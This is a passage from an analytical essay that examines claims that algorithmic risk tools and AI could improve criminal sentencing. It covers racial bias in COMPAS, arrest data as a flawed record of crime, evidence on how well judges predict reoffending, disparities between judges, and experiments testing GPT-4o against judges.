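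Hunter and Bagaric cite a more encouraging case from Nashville, where the developers of a bail tool tested its risk factors on local Black defendants. Each factor predicted rearrest and missed court dates, and the factors had no statistically significant disparate impact on Black defendants. This result is less reassuring if the test included few people, because a real difference may not reach statistical significance in a small sample.

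The most useful evidence in either article is a simulation by the Center for Court Innovation (2019), which applied different policies to the same people. As Bagaric and colleagues describe it, the researchers took about 175,000 defendants arrested in New York City in 2015 and built a tool from nine factors, which covered criminal history, current charges, age and gender but not race. In every racial group, rearrest rates rose steadily with the risk category. The researchers then compared three ways of deciding whom to detain before trial:

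- **Judges' actual decisions.** Judges detained 26% of defendants. The rates were apparently 31% for Black defendants, 25% for Hispanic defendants and 22% for white defendants.
- **The risk score alone.** Total detention fell by 9%. The false positive rates were 22% for Black defendants, 16% for Hispanic defendants and 10% for white defendants.
- **The score combined with a limit on charges.** Only people charged with a violent felony or domestic violence could count as moderate or high risk. Detention fell by 51%, and the false positive rates were 13%, 14% and 13%.

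The second policy repeats ProPublica's result with a tool that does not use race as an input. The false positive rate for Black defendants is more than double the rate for white defendants. It is unclear whether this is better or worse than the judges' record, because the article gives detention rates for the judges but false positive rates for the tool. The third policy almost eliminates the gap by changing which defendants a court could detain, without removing a proxy from the formula. This supports using risk scores, but it also suggests that Hunter and Bagaric look for the remedy in the wrong place.

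### When arrests are a poor record of crime

The PCRA study and the New York simulation test predictions against later arrests. Mayson objects that arrests are a distorted record of crime. In 2017, police who reported to the FBI made arrests for only 45.6% of the violent offences and 17.6% of the property offences they recorded. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black users far more often. Federal investigators found racial disparities in arrests in New Orleans, Ferguson and Baltimore that crime rates alone could not explain.

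Suppose two men each have a 40% chance of committing a crime in the next two years, but police would arrest the first for half of such crimes and the second for a quarter. Their chances of arrest are then 20% and 10%, so a tool that predicts arrests perfectly will give the first man twice the score. A calibration test will not expose the problem, because it checks the scores against the same arrests.

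Deleting variables doesn't solve this problem. A developer could make the two men's scores equal by removing everything that correlates with race, but would lose a lot of real information about risk. The developer also wouldn't know how much to remove. Some of the difference in arrest rates may reflect real differences in offending, which Mayson attributes to segregation and poverty, but nobody knows the true offending rates, so nobody can tell how much.

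Bagaric and colleagues admit that police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely and so record more of the crime there. They reply that inadequate data are a design fault that developers can overcome. But developers would have to know who committed the crimes that police never solved to overcome this fault. The article cites Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* in a footnote to its statement that bias is not a necessary feature of AI systems. Mayson argues nearly the opposite, that any method of prediction will carry past inequality into the future if the event it predicts has happened more often to people of one race.

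That argument applies to judges too, since they read the same criminal records. Mayson therefore rejects the call to abandon algorithms and return to judges' own predictions, as do the authors. She proposes predicting only serious crimes for which the data are trustworthy, and responding to high risk with help instead of detention where possible.

Predicting only serious crime would improve on the general COMPAS score, which according to ProPublica counted offences as minor as driving with an expired licence. Skeem and Lowenkamp think arrests for violence are a fair measure of violent crime, though Mayson takes no position on that. But violent crime is much rarer. In ProPublica's data, only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime went on to commit one, so a court that detained them all would be wrong about four in five.

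### Leaving out race, age and gender

Ignoring race can make a tool less fair to Black defendants. Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, recalls that three arrests there were a sign of serious trouble for a white man but meant little for a Black man, because police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. A formula that ignores race treats the two records alike, and so overstates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's.

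Tool developers Richard Berk and Marie VanNostrand each found that past convictions for minor offences predicted less about Black defendants than about white ones. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission dropped past arrests from its proposed tool for a similar reason and accepted some loss of accuracy. Hunter and Bagaric recommend this kind of repair. A machine-learning program that used race as an input could instead give the same arrest less weight for a Black defendant. This might be fairer and more accurate, but most legal scholars think the US Constitution forbids using race in this way.

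The two articles are inconsistent about other traits that people cannot change. Bagaric and colleagues write that age and gender should not affect the outcome of a case. In the other article, published the same year, Hunter and colleagues would include both because young people and men reoffend more often.

If the aim is an accurate score, the Broward data are a reason to include gender. Among people COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of the women, so the same rating overstated the risk from women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but ProPublica found that Broward County did not use it.

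Hunter and colleagues say risk scores should include gender because it predicts reoffending. Race also predicted rearrest in Broward County, but they don't want courts to add it to the score. They need another principle to explain why a man may get a longer sentence because other men reoffend, while a Black defendant may not get one because other Black defendants were rearrested.

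## Whether prediction tools improve on judges

Hunter and Bagaric base their factual case on the claims that judges predict reoffending barely better than a coin toss and that the best tools predict it with about 70% accuracy. There is almost no research behind the claim about judges. The 70% figure is supported by decent research, though it means less than it seems to.

### Where the coin toss comes from

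Bagaric and colleagues support the coin-toss claim with one footnote, citing a 2012 article by Bagaric and Theo Alexander. The footnote doesn't include any experiment or count of judges' forecasts. In the 2012 article's title, Bagaric and Alexander call incapacitation (imprisoning offenders so that they can't harm the public) a fallacy and propose imprisoning only sex and violent offenders. Bagaric may therefore have first used poor forecasting as a reason to send fewer people to prison, and only later as a reason to use computers.

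The comparison with a coin goes back to a dispute about psychiatrists. Bruce Ennis and Thomas Litwack put "Flipping Coins in the Courtroom" in the title of a 1974 law review article on psychiatric testimony. In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one in three of their predictions of violence. Neither work tested judges, and the people in the studies Monahan relied on were mentally ill, had been violent before and were living in institutions.

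Bagaric and colleagues also report that diagnoses and predictions of mental illness were only 50–54% accurate until the end of the twentieth century. But the review they cite is about the reliability of diagnosis, which normally means how often two psychiatrists agree about the same patient, even if both are wrong.

It is hard to measure how well judges predict. They rarely write down a probability, and no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues, 2018) addressed the second problem in a study of bail in New York City. Cases there are assigned to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, since their later conduct was known. An algorithm then chose which of these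 people it would have jailed, until the total share of defendants jailed matched that of the stricter judges.

The researchers estimated that the algorithm could cut failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures. These results are simulated, and "failure" in the main analysis meant missing court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. Still, this is much better evidence for Hunter and Bagaric's case than the coin toss.

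Both 2020 articles cite a 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues only in a footnote. The review covered 136 studies that compared formulas with human experts on questions of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a few studies. These results support a modest advantage for formulas, but they don't support the claim that judges are guessing.

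### Why 70% accuracy can mean very little

The 70% figure applies only to the best tools, in the hands of trained staff. Its value depends heavily on how many people reoffend.

Suppose a tool correctly flags 70% of the people who will reoffend and correctly clears 70% of those who won't. If 500 out of 1,000 people will reoffend, it flags 350 of them and 150 others, so 70% of its warnings are right. If only 100 will reoffend, it flags 70 of them and 270 others, so only 21% of its warnings are right. The tool is 70% accurate in both cases. In the second case, predicting that nobody will reoffend would be 90% accurate but useless to a court.

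Bagaric and colleagues also report that the tools produce between 50% and 85% "true positives". If this means the share of reoffenders a tool flags, readers also need the false positive rate to judge its accuracy, since a tool that flagged everyone would flag 100% of reoffenders.

Researchers often use another measure, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that, in a random pair of one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the tool gave the reoffender the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A lower rate of reoffending doesn't by itself change the AUC. When the authors write that the PCRA, the federal probation tool, was accurate in more than 70% of cases, they are probably reporting an AUC of just over 0.7. That would mean the tool ranks about seven in ten such pairs correctly, not that it makes the right forecast for seven in ten offenders.

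### The experiment with online volunteers

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS's predictions with those of people who had no legal training. They recruited about 400 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used the records of 1,000 defendants. Participants read seven facts about each defendant (COMPAS can draw on 137), predicted whether that person would reoffend within two years, and then learned whether they had been right.

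The participants' majority answer was correct for 67% of defendants, and COMPAS was correct for 65%. Individual participants were typically correct for about 62%. Another 400 participants, who were also told the defendant's race, did about as well. Dressel and Farid then showed that a formula using only age and the number of past convictions could match COMPAS.

Bagaric and colleagues report the main result but wrongly say that the defendants came from several states. All of them came from ProPublica's Broward County data. The result casts doubt on both of the authors' figures, because a well-known tool did no better than a crowd of strangers, and the strangers did much better than chance.

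However, the experiment gave the human participants unusually favorable conditions. Nearly half the defendants reoffended, and participants saw a short list of relevant facts and were told after each answer whether they were right. A judge reads a long file and may never hear what happened to the defendant.

Lin, Jung, Goel and colleagues (2020) changed these conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They got nearly the same result when they repeated the original set-up, but algorithms predicted better than people in the three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants received no feedback, and algorithms also did better when both had more information. In some tests the algorithms came close to 90% accuracy, against about 60% for people. The 90% overstates what the tools can do, because where few defendants reoffend, a formula can reach a similar figure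 by predicting that almost no one will. The finding about feedback is more useful, because courts could tell judges whether their past defendants reoffended, which might improve their forecasts whether or not they use a tool.

### How much judges differ

Accuracy is only half of the authors' complaint about judges. The other half is that the sentence depends on who happens to hear the case. Hunter and colleagues give figures from three federal courts:

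- **Boston.** The three most lenient judges gave average sentences of 25.5 months or less. Two others gave more than double that.
- **Dallas.** The judges' median sentences ranged from 60 to 121.5 months.
- **Washington, DC.** The medians ranged from 27 to 77 months.

The last two come from a study of about 370,000 federal sentences by a research centre at Syracuse University, which found smaller differences in some other districts. The medians don't come from identical cases, so a judge who happened to get more serious crimes would look harsher. But if a court assigns cases at random, chance alone is unlikely to produce gaps this wide over many cases. This is one of the strongest parts of the authors' argument.

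Both 2020 articles also cite a weaker example, a 2011 study by Shai Danziger and colleagues of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of a session, almost never by the end, and about 65% of the time again after a food break. The authors take this as proof that tired judges decide badly and that algorithms, which don't tire, would do better.

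In the same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they allowed for legal representation. Bagaric and colleagues also defend the study, noting that the judge did not know what the next case contained and that cases were usually heard in the order the lawyers arrived.

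In 2016 Andreas Glöckner offered another explanation for the drop in favourable rulings before lunch. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave mostly refusals for the end of the session. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could account for much of the drop even if no one was tired or hungry. The original study also didn't measure whether the released prisoners reoffended, so it can't show that decisions after lunch were better than those before.

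### Is a more consistent sentence a better one?

Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that using a computer to make judges agree would by itself improve sentencing. Ryberg is responding to the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao, who proposed an algorithm that would show judges how they and their colleagues had treated similar cases. Judges could ignore it, but Chiao expects their sentences to move towards the average. Ryberg accepts this but asks whether the average is the right sentence.

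The two judges in the earlier burglary example give 12 and 24 months. If both gave 18 months instead, and the burglars deserved 18, two errors of six months would disappear. But if the burglars deserved only six months, the original sentences would be too long by 6 and 18 months and the new ones by 12 months each, so the total excess would still be 24 months. Many philosophers who think punishment should fit the crime also think that present sentences are much too long, so for them the second case is the realistic one.

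Defenders of consistency can reply that each extra month of undeserved prison is worse than the last, so two errors of 12 months are better than one of six and one of 18. Ryberg considers this reply in a note and reports knowing of no one who has defended it. Yet Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, says that many theories of sentencing treat large errors as disproportionately bad, especially when they are too harsh. If Thomsen is right, reducing disparity is usually worth something even when the average is wrong, though less than lowering the average.

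Ryberg also considers whether equal treatment is valuable in itself. It probably is, but it can't be all that matters, or a 20-year sentence for one petty thief would be a reason to give the next one 20 years too. There is not yet a theory for deciding how many months of excessive punishment equality can justify. Ryberg ends with a dilemma. A program that learns from real sentences will reproduce whatever is wrong with them. Training it on ideal sentences instead would require judges to work out thousands of them in advance, and a legislature that wanted the present, harsher sentences would never adopt the program.

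Thomsen accepts the first half of the dilemma and would therefore abandon machine learning for sentencing. Thomsen would instead have people decide what makes a sentence just and write the rules by hand. If they can't agree, they could give each theory a weight. In Thomsen's example, three theories recommend 30, 180 and 135 days, with probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, and the weighted sentence is about 101 days. Thomsen argues that such a program could in principle come closer to justice than judges do, since it would apply the whole theory every time.

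Thomsen nevertheless concludes that we perhaps shouldn't try. Politicians win votes by promising harsher punishment, and judges sometimes soften the results. A binding program would stop judges from doing so. Thomsen fears that politicians would write the program, whereas Hunter and colleagues worry that politicians would use such programs to attack lenient judges.

Neither philosopher is mainly replying to Hunter, Bagaric and Stobbs. Ryberg cites their 2017 article for the claim that AI could save time, and lists it in a note among discussions of transparency and trust. Thomsen cites it once, in a list of works that disagree about automated sentencing. But Ryberg's dilemma applies directly to the network described in the two 2020 articles, which is trained on past sentences, though not to a tool that only forecasts reoffending.

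Chiao thinks we should compare computers with the courts we have, not with an ideal that no court has reached. Hunter and Bagaric argue in a similar way. A chapter from Leiden University, *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, agrees that a small improvement is worth having, but points out that nobody can recognise one without knowing what the ideal is. It proposes legitimacy as the standard. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine* gives a shorter version of the case for judges. A sentence is also a moral message to the offender, the victim and the public, and a machine may never be able to deliver one. That is a reason for a judge to pronounce and explain the sentence, but less clearly a reason to ignore a good forecast when deciding it.

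### What judges do with the scores

The authors are disappointed that 59% of the Virginia defendants whom the state's tool rated as low risk still went to prison. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have gone to prison without the tool. Virginia designed it to find lower-risk people among nonviolent offenders who otherwise faced prison or jail, so keeping 41% of the low-risk group out of prison might count as a success.

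*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) compared sentences in Virginia before and after the state introduced its risk assessment tool. Judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to high scorers and shorter ones to low scorers, but the researchers found no clear fall in either imprisonment or reoffending. One reason was that the tool rated young people as higher risk, while judges regarded them as less to blame and sentenced them more leniently. Judges who departed from the score were also weighing blame, so they weren't necessarily forecasting badly.

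The results were similar for bail in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases from before and after the change and found that the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The effect faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes did not fall.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. This finding comes closest to supporting the coin-toss claim, but it covers only the cases in which judges disagreed with the tool. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked.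 Recording overrides, as federal officials advised the Nashville courts to do, would help identify these judges.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the court gave the judge scores from the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor bail tool, in some cases and withheld them in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the tool would have made them worse. The trial covered one county and one simple tool, so it doesn't refute the New York study, which used a more powerful algorithm and far more data. But it shows that a court can't assume its tool will make better decisions than its judges.

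### Language models in the judge's place

The same researchers also tried a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, on the Dane County cases, and it too did worse than the judge.

Posner and Saran (2025) tested another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in *Judge AI*. They gave it an invented appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and which side precedent supported. The judges responded to sympathy but hardly to precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse, much as law students had, and changing its instructions didn't make it behave like the judges.

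Whether that counts for or against the model depends on what judges should do. Hunter and Bagaric want similar cases to end alike, so they should welcome a judge that a sympathetic defendant can't sway. But the facts that arouse sympathy are sometimes also grounds for mercy. Neither experiment had a model choose a prison term, and both used models that newer ones had far surpassed by late 2026, so they provide little evidence of how accurate a current model would be.

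### Punishing someone for a forecast

Even if the tools came to predict reoffending much better than any judge, a defendant could still object to extra years in prison for a crime they haven't committed and may never commit.

Bagaric and colleagues first reply that courts already base sentences on predictions of reoffending. They quote the sentencing scholar Kevin Reitz, who observes that American prison terms have depended on predictions or guesses about future behaviour for at least a century. This is a good answer to people who object only when a computer makes the forecast, but not to those who think the judges were wrong too. A formula may also make the practice harder to resist, because judges may be more hesitant to dismiss a number than a vague impression.

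Both 2020 articles also quote Christopher Slobogin, a law professor who defends risk-based sentencing. Slobogin argues that such a sentence depends on what a person will do, not on what the person is. In his view, age or gender is only evidence of future conduct and, like circumstantial evidence at a trial, needn't be blameworthy in itself. But circumstantial evidence helps to prove a past act, which is what the defendant is punished for, and a risk score can't prove an act that hasn't happened. Slobogin adds that the US Supreme Court has upheld even death sentences that depended on a finding of future danger, but this shows only that the practice is lawful.

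Bagaric and colleagues' best reply is that thousands of offenders serve needless or overlong terms because of bad forecasts, and that better ones would spare them. Suppose a court gives extra time to 100 people, of whom 60 would have reoffended and 40 would not. If a better tool raises the 60 to 80, the number serving extra time needlessly falls from 40 to 20. That is a large benefit, and anyone who wants to ban the tools but let judges go on guessing has to explain why the 20 people the tool would spare should stay in prison. But the objection also covers the 80, who are serving extra time for crimes they would have committed but haven't.

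A court could keep most of the benefit of forecasts by using them only to shorten sentences. Some theories, which Thomsen mentions, hold that what an offender deserves sets an upper limit on the punishment. The judge would set that limit from the crime alone and then go below it for people with low scores, so nobody would serve more time than the crime deserved. Virginia meant its tool to work roughly this way. Even then, a 19-year-old might serve longer than an equally guilty 50-year-old because other 19-year-olds reoffend more often.
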